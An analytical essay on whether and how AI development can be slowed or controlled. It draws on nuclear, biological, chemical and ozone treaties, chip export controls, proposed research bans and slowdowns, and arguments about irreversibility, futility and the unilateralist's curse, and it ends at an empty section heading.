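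In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire the bomb. International inspectors check that they are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civil uses. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop secret weapons programmes.

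Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. The treaty can't explain the whole difference, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if nobody acted, and some of the countries that worried him may never have wanted a bomb very much. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that the treaty failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a pause would not rein in AI either. The effort to limit their spread has also involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In June 2025, for example, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

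The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it, and Boris Yeltsin's government did not admit until 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

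A 1925 agreement banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and Iraq killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with them in the 1980s. A stricter treaty, in force since 1997, bans possession and provides for inspections of chemical plants. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Most generals lost little from the ban, because wind scatters gas and well-equipped troops have masks and suits. Syria's government, which was fighting people who mostly had no such protection, used sarin in 2017, four years after it joined the treaty and supposedly gave up its stocks.

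The most successful of these agreements, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, covers the chemicals, mainly CFCs, that were destroying the ozone layer. Anyone can look up how to make CFCs, but making them on a large scale takes a factory, and governments closed those factories in stages. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

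No binding worldwide treaty bans human cloning, although many countries do. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996 and a Chinese team has since cloned monkeys, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Anyone who does the same risks their career, and perhaps prison, for a procedure that few parents want and that could harm the child.

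### Were these technologies easy to refuse?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is more common than people think. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and much of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s. Such restraint can lead to deaths, since the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. People can also neglect a valuable discovery when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than most people assume.

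Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, similarly argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have often delayed, abandoned or never built promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

A long list of successes proves little if people mostly held back from things they did not want. Grace raises this doubt about weapons of mass destruction, which she says may not be useful. It applies to most of the five cases above. CFCs had substitutes, gas was a poor weapon against a modern army, and cloning has few customers. The Soviet government wanted biological weapons, so it cheated. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that restraint can work against strong temptation, since several governments wanted them badly and either gave up or took decades to get them. Such lists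 also undercount restraint, because a technology that nobody built leaves historians little to find. These two biases mean that nobody can use the lists to calculate the odds of restraint in AI.

AI is more tempting than cloning because it earns companies a great deal of money and governments expect it to bring military power. Grace answers that if a system would probably destroy whoever built it, it is worthless to its builder, so refusing to build it takes no unusual self-denial. This is a good answer only if the people in charge believe in the danger, and many do not.

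### What governments can control instead

Where restraint worked, governments mostly controlled things that people cannot copy, rather than the knowledge itself. Economists call such things rivalrous. If one country has a kilogram of enriched uranium, no other country can have the same kilogram. The Knight essay argues that non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs a scarce material. Factories, money and specialists' time are rivalrous too. Withholding legitimacy works in a similar way, because a scientist needs a licence, a job and willing colleagues, all of which other people can withdraw.

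In AI, the nearest thing to uranium is the advanced chip. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, in data centres that are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, which will make chips harder to control if it succeeds. Skilled people are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

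Chip controls limit who can train the next model, but they do much less to stop people from using models they have already downloaded, since a single server can run even Kimi K3. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that banning websites and cloud companies from offering dangerous models would still make them hard to get. The models would end up in the same underworld as stolen credit cards, where ordinary businesses do not go. MacCarthy compares this to gun laws, which save lives even though some criminals ignore them. The comparison is weaker when one person could cause a catastrophe, because stopping most people is then not enough. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach computers abroad, and wants the United States to work with China on the problem.

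Control of chips also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues put the yearly fall in the computation needed at a factor of three, close to the rate in the cost model described earlier. If a capability takes N₀ chips to train today, then after *t* years it takes

N(t) = N₀ / 3ᵗ

assuming the same chips and a training run of the same length. For a capability that needs 100,000 chips today, the numbers fall like this:

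| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 140 |
| 8 | 15 |

A satellite can spot the data centre in the first row, but the chips in the last row would fit in a cupboard, and better chips would make this possible sooner. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, compared this shrinking need for hardware to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

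### A ban on research as well as chips

One response to this erosion is to ban the research that causes it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a paper with a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

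The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². OpenAI used about five times the upper limit to train gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored building. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could require slow cables between the chips in larger clusters, so that owners could run existing models but would find it impractical to train new ones.

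Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep their existing knowledge and go on using today's models. They assume that governments can prevent new discoveries, which is more plausible than erasing old ones. The treaty would restrict research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training one model across many small clusters. Without these restrictions, the limit on chips would fail in a few years, and a single idea could make it fail sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

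To enforce the research ban, officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Parts of this have precedents. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. In the 1990s an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

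The surveillance is the hardest part to defend. Governments would monitor thousands of people for what they might discover and could punish them for publishing mathematics. An authoritarian government could turn the same powers on its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, between one and ten people might control it. That argument should persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

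If AI could speed up medicine, a halt lasting decades would also lead to deaths by delaying cures. The father of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The treaty would still allow specialised AI for medical research, so the world would lose only the cures that need more general systems, though nobody knows how many there are. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss.

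Cheating would be harder than it was for the Soviet Union, because this treaty would have inspectors. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. In August 2025 they also judged that existing models were not obviously good enough to help much with building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But in September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was now the main reason for faster progress. If he is right, people could use models they have already downloaded to do some of the forbidden research. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive.

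### Slowing the leaders

Other people want to slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. The employees therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

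Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make models safer. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws to bring this about. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new model and admit outside evaluators, and the government could block training that it considered too dangerous. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

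Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. His plan depends on the leading companies knowing things that their rivals do not. A slowdown among American companies gives them time only until someone outside it catches up. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that, to protect that lead, he would restrict China's access to chips, guard weights and training methods more closely, and crack down on distillation.

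The main weakness of the waiting period is that it would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because companies would have to wait again with each new model. They are still short because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

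Both sets of estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland also calls his figures highly uncertain. Amodei could also reply that 60 to 90 days is only a starting point, since a regulator could lengthen the wait substantially, and he wants separate limits on how fast the whole industry advances. Grace criticises people who treat a restriction as worthless because it cannot last for ever. Four months of delay may be worth having, but it is well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

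Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he would pause AI research now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is, which nobody can yet settle.

Another question is who should decide whether to slow a technology down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its head, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation, since one company that refused to slow down could put everyone at risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a contradiction in Anthropic's conduct, because a company that races ahead to set a good example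 also encourages others to race.

### Using the delay to prepare

Toner assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever governments do. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks export controls on chips can limit who builds the most advanced models, but not who can use a capability that gets cheaper every year, such as helping a beginner make a virus.

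She proposes treating the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly foresee what criminals will soon be able to do, and ends when criminals can do it. In that time, governments and companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks, develop vaccines that work against many viruses and help power companies strengthen their computer security. The current move to post-quantum cryptography is an attempt to use such a buffer.

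Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They warned that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and that the limits obstruct good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation avoids much of this obstruction, because people keep the benefits of AI while others work on the defences. It also needs less surveillance, though still some, since a company that screens DNA orders has to check its customers. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise expects AI security to eventually resemble fraud prevention more than nuclear non-proliferation.

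The buffer may be too short. Open-weight models have recently taken three to six months to match the best public closed ones, and a hospital or water company would struggle to replace its computer systems in that time. Most of the useful warning therefore has to come from forecasts made before the first dangerous model exists. In early 2025, Toner thought experts could already foresee AI helping beginners make known viruses. In the laboratory trial that summer, AI gave beginners no measurable advantage in the central tasks, so that warning seems to have come early enough to be useful. Governments can also lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying the spread of a capability, which Toner supports.

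Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, likely including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to make and extremely hard to defend against. Even where a good defence is possible, attackers may be ready first. Toner concedes that her approach could fail, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. She still thinks it is a better use of effort than trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading, because the controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year. She does not make this claim about AI systems that escape human control. People have adapted to many dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

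## Does the permanence of knowledge strengthen reversibility arguments or make them pointless?

Most people who argue about how to control AI agree that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread widely. Some conclude that developers should hold back while they are unsure of the consequences. Others conclude that holding back is pointless, because the capability will spread whatever any one developer does.

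### Opposite conclusions from the same fact

The argument for waiting applies the reversibility argument to knowledge, such as a scientific method or a model's weights:

1. Nobody can take knowledge back after its release.
2. Someone who withholds knowledge can still release it later.
3. We are unsure whether releasing it would do more good than harm, and we expect to learn more.
4. When we are unsure and expect to learn more, we should prefer the choice we can undo.
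5. So we should withhold the knowledge for now.

The futility argument starts from the same premise:

1. Nobody can take knowledge back after its release.
2. If we withhold it, somebody else will discover it and release it.
3. So the knowledge will become permanently public whatever we choose.
4. A result that follows from every choice gives us no reason to prefer one of them.
5. So the permanence of a release gives us no reason to withhold.

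American politicians have used a version of the futility argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which people from the industry often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal concluded that a pause would not happen, although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

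The claim that somebody else will release the knowledge is a prediction about other people. The argument for waiting depends on a similar prediction, because withholding something keeps the choice open only until somebody else releases it. The two sides therefore disagree about how long others will take. They also disagree about whether the date matters. If knowledge becomes public in 2035 instead of 2027, people have eight more years to prepare, so releasing and withholding it have different results.

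### Balls from an urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck.

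His main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep such a method secret. But to persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the students shut out of their laboratories would have guessed the reason. Even if cities had burned and the survivors had forgotten the method, physicists would have found it again once they resumed their research.

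Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make countries cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation, Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

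Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn supports both the argument for waiting and the argument that waiting may be pointless. If the urn may contain a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, anyone about to draw has a good reason to wait. But many people are drawing at once, so one person's caution may not prevent someone else from drawing it.

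Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom's urn metaphor wrongly treats invention as a lottery. Engineers develop new technologies step by step from existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map which inventions lead to which, identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection by suggesting that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour.

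A map of dangerous inventions could itself be dangerous, because it would show readers that those inventions are possible. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes how Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but would not explain it fully. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. In this case the hint was not enough to make a bomb, because that still required plutonium, which governments control.

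Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. He thinks many disputes about dangerous research depend on which hypothesis people believe. For most of his life he took the friendly one for granted and favoured open research, but he now doubts that scientists should explore everything openly for ever.

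He also points out that the danger of an invention depends on its surroundings. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, where fire is practically unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they understood chemistry, but then anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the deserts alight. Similarly, the danger of a new virus depends on what people's immune systems can already fight. An invention that would be a black ball today might therefore be a grey one once people have prepared for it.

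Other critics object to the remedy. Bostrom argues that general protection would need much stronger global governance and police who could stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. To show what intensive policing might involve, he describes a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and computers analyse the recordings. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see this as an example of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. They fear that a small elite would define humanity's interests and present its own power as protection.

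A commenter on the essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that people often misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only against certain threats, such as an easily made pandemic that could kill billions. Bostrom also says he has not settled whether it would be desirable overall. Hobson and Corry's objection matters to anyone who values reversibility, because a government that watched everyone could stop its citizens from organising to end the surveillance. But the objection does not show that the urn contains no black balls.

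### Will somebody else always do it?

In *The Future of Humanity*, published ten years before the urn paper, Bostrom (2009) proposed an idea close to the futility argument. According to his technological completion conjecture, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even a capability that everyone neglects should eventually arrive, because better instruments and understanding will make it so easy to obtain that a tiny effort is enough.

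He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to build, or people might be able to build it but never do so, even as other research continues.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't establish the futility argument, because it would be true whether people obtained a capability next year or in five centuries. Bostrom also notes that people who have a capability may never use it. Anyone arguing that withholding something today is futile has to show that others will release it soon, which the conjecture does not predict.

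In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks that the major kinds of technology tend to appear eventually, but that people can greatly change their timing, order and details. The rates of rediscovery he collected elsewhere are low for ordinary work, and he roughly estimates that at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. He also describes how the First World War divided scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The two sides' papers then diverged in subject, which would not have happened if each discovery simply followed from the last. The war also changed what governments wanted from scientists, so isolation may not fully explain the divergence.

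These rates probably understate how soon a rival will match an AI capability, because many well-funded companies are pursuing the same capabilities and know they are valuable. But companies pursue them partly because they expect others to succeed. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly objects that forecasters who assume technology follows its own logic overlook what people and institutions can change. The futility argument can therefore help make itself true, because anyone who accepts it has one less reason to hold back.

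The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this choice in 1939, when he realised that uranium might cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that he first decided to tell nobody, though he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. He was right that others would discover the chain reaction, but this did not mean Germany was close to a bomb.

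### What a delay buys

A simple model can show how much depends on other people's speed. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that others are equally likely to release the knowledge in any month, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per month, so that they take 1/λ months on average. If a developer withholds it for *T* months, the public gets it at the end of that time or when somebody else releases it, whichever comes first. Compared with releasing it today, the average delay in months is

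(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

If others take four months on average, roughly how far open-weight models have recently lagged behind closed ones, λ is 0.25. Withholding for a year then gains about 3.8 months, and withholding for five years only about 4.0. If others take ten years on average, withholding for a year gains about 11.4 months. The futility argument is therefore correct that a developer with fast rivals gains little from a long period of secrecy, but incorrect that the developer gains nothing.

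The value of those months depends on what people do with them. Suppose that the knowledge will cause the same amount of harm each month from its release until a defence is ready. Defenders start work today, and the developer withholds the knowledge until they finish. If others would take four months on average to release it, the results are:

| Months needed for the defence | Average months of harm avoided | Share of harm avoided | Chance that the defence is ready before any release |
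|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 70% | 47% |
| 6 | 3.1 | 52% | 22% |
| 12 | 3.8 | 32% | 5% |
| 24 | 4.0 | 17% | 0.2% |

Withholding prevents most of the harm when the defence takes three months. If a single attack would be catastrophic, the last column matters most, and a 47 per cent chance of having the defence ready in time is far better than no chance. If the defence takes two years, withholding still prevents some harm but almost never lasts long enough to prevent all of it.

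Delay protects people only if defenders use the time to prepare. If they start work only after the release, because nobody warned them or because they need to study the released model, they will take just as long and the same harm will happen later. Delay also postpones benefits. If a new method would save 1,000 lives a month, withholding it for an average of 3.8 months would result in about 3,800 deaths that it could have prevented.

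Bostrom also answers people who say they might as well develop something because somebody else will. If a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery arrived, the scientist would be wasting time and money. The strict futility argument therefore gives no more reason to release something than to withhold it, though a company may have a separate reason to release it, such as the profit from being first.

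### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also have option value, because the developer may find out whether a release would be harmful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release has a 60 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 120 units of harm. Releasing it today has an average value of 12 units (60 − 48). Suppose also that research could show which outcome would occur, at a loss of 10 units. If nobody else could release it meanwhile, the developer could do the research first and release it only if it was beneficial, for an average of 50 units (60 − 10).

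If somebody else releases it before the research is finished, the developer loses the choice and the money is wasted, so the average value falls to 2 units. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance of somebody else releasing it first is below about 79 per cent. If rivals take four months on average, the chance reaches 79 per cent after a little over six months, so the developer should wait for a three-month study but not for a two-year one.

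A developer will rarely know how fast its rivals are. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that nobody else will ever release the knowledge, and an even chance that others will do so in four months on average. Withholding the knowledge for a year would then delay its release by an average of 7.9 months. If the year passes and nobody else has released it, the developer can be about 95 per cent sure that nobody else will, and it can still release the knowledge itself.

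The model's weakest assumption is that λ doesn't depend on what the developer does. Announcing the discovery would probably encourage rivals and raise λ, while an agreement to hold back would lower it. If an agreement doubled the average wait to eight months, the chance of finishing a twelve-month defence in time would rise from 5 to 22 per cent. But such agreements are hard to keep when any one member can break them.

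### How one actor can decide for everyone

Gregory Lewis asked whether the publication of the horsepox method was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious person decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues show that this can happen even if everyone wants only what is best for the world. Some people overestimate the value of an action and others underestimate it. If any of them can act alone, the person with the highest estimate will act first, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

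If *N* actors decide independently and each has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to release something, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A single wrong decision is enough to give the whole group the wrong result. If 20 actors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of making one, the group's chance of getting the wrong result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, each actor's chance would have to be about a quarter of 1 per cent.

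The curse is most severe when a release cannot be undone. If a majority could undo a release, a lasting mistake would need at least 10 of the 20 actors to be wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 90 million. If nobody can undo it, one actor's mistake is enough, even when the other 19 decide correctly. Wrongly withholding something useful is easier to correct, because any other actor can still release it. Bostrom and colleagues note that a milder form of the curse applies to reversible actions, since undoing them takes effort and the harm may come first.

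The spread of wild rabbits in Australia shows how permanent a single decision can be. Many people could have introduced them, but hardly any rabbits lived there until 1859, when Thomas Austin, a rich landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and other landowners could not reverse his decision by keeping rabbits off their own land.

The 64 per cent figure assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. Real scientists and companies read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If all 20 always agreed, the chance of a wrong release would be 5 per cent. The true chance is probably between the two.

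One actor's restraint can still matter when many others could release the knowledge. Suppose each actor's 5 per cent chance covers a year. If one of the 20 withholds the knowledge, the other 19 together have a 62 per cent chance of releasing it within the year. Under the delay model, that decision delays the release by an average of about 7.7 months.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share what they know before deciding, defer to a vote or an existing law, or discount their own optimism. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the value to be above zero, but if there are four actors, each should require an estimate of at least 1, the size of the typical error. Biologists tried something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain genetic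 experiments until they had discussed the safety concerns. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines at a meeting in Asilomar, California, the following February.

A vote is harder to arrange when the discovery is secret, because the voters would have to know what they were voting on. A vote could also have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, since most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses such cases to argue against conformity, because many people who defied their peers are now heroes. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle, though they suspect that people better remember the cases where defiance turned out well. They also suggest that scholars used to defer to authority too much, and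 that the curse may have offset this.

A related problem is that a single refusal can block an action that needs everyone's agreement. If a pause in AI development needed all 20 developers, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of joining, the chance of getting all of them would be 36 per cent. If every member could also veto ending the pause, it could last too long. People who want to make AI decisions reversible therefore have to consider who could end a restriction as well as who could break it.

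### If all learning is irreversible

Applied to knowledge, the triviality objection is that a rule against releasing anything that nobody can take back would forbid nearly all research. Publishing a vaccine is as permanent as publishing a virus, and a method for making AI safer is as hard to erase as a method for making it more powerful. Withholding research also has permanent results, because some people will die waiting for a cure.

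Bostrom accepts that nobody should try to stop research in general, because he thinks ending all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks people can sensibly avoid particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for letting countries produce bomb material in smaller plants. A useful rule about reversibility must therefore explain why scientists should avoid research on laser enrichment but publish research on vaccines.

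One way to repair the rule is to measure irreversibility by how long a lost capability would take to rebuild, instead of treating it as all or nothing. If a company deletes the only copies of a closed model, a rival might need years to reproduce its abilities. Nobody can impose that delay after millions of people have downloaded a model. A company could also estimate how much time a release would save dangerous people. If a criminal group could build the capability itself in two weeks, releasing it would remove much less protection than if the group needed five years.

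Using reconstitution time as a guide answers the claim that every action is equally irreversible, but it doesn't distinguish vaccines from viruses. Publishing either one saves other people years of work, which is why scientists publish vaccines. Anyone who uses this guide also has to decide which capabilities the world is better off without.

The measure is more helpful when people apply it to their own skills. Suppose a hospital lets AI make its diagnoses. If its doctors keep practising, they can take the work back within days. If the hospital stops training them, it may need ten years to replace them, because diagnosis depends partly on tacit knowledge. The model's weights will still be there, provided somebody keeps copies and working computers. The hospital can therefore keep its doctors in charge now and still hand over to AI later, but once it has handed over, it may be unable to go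 back.

The best reason to think that the permanence of knowledge strengthens the case for human control is that people who keep control today can still use AI later. The knowledge of how to build AI lasts without much effort, while human skill needs constant practice. Keeping control still has drawbacks. For example, a hospital that keeps its doctors in control has to pay them as well as its AI bills, and patients suffer if the AI would have made better diagnoses.

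Another way to repair the rule is to count irreversible harms instead of irreversible knowledge. The genetic sequence of smallpox, for example, is permanently public, but the disease has not returned. Under this version, a vaccine is acceptable because it prevents deaths, and deaths from withholding it count against secrecy. But somebody has to predict the harms, and the reason to prefer reversible choices was that the harms were uncertain.

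Predictions are especially difficult when a few people could do enormous damage. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving the number helps only if too few of them remain to destroy it, and nobody knows in advance whether that would take one person or thousands.

For human control of AI, this repair shifts attention from what a system knows to what it can do without permission. Letting a model run a power grid with no way for the operators to override it would threaten human control, but the mere existence of a model that can explain how the grid works would not. People could then let AI knowledge spread widely while refusing to give any system powers they could not take back.

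### Protecting the capacity to respond

The most promising way to repair reversibility arguments is to ask whether an action leaves people able to notice and correct mistakes. A vaccine and a better method for detecting faults in an AI model both add to that ability, even though nobody can withdraw either. Releasing a weapon before anyone has a defence against it reduces that ability. People can apply this test without predicting every harm, because they can often tell whether they will have the time, skills and equipment to deal with surprises.

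This fits Bostrom's account of vulnerabilities, which open when a danger appears and close when people can afford adequate protection. He recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything, they can still try to invent the defence first. Nielsen adds that markets provide too little shared protection, because a company cannot charge everyone who benefits. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their models do, including openly released ones.

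The repair has limits. Bostrom says the world becomes permanently vulnerable if no defence against a technology is possible and people keep the ability to make it, and he thinks nuclear weapons may already be such a case. A government could also justify almost any new power as part of its capacity to respond, the danger that concerns Hobson and Corry. The rule should therefore apply to the government's powers too, because an emergency power that citizens could not remove after it turned out to be a mistake would reduce their capacity to respond.

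To keep this capacity with AI, people need an off switch, but they also need ways to detect problems without relying only on the system itself, the legal authority to intervene, and staff or simpler machines that can do the work while the system is off. If a bank's managers are allowed to switch off its AI but doing so would stop payments, they have much less control than they do on paper.

### Control when everyone has the technology

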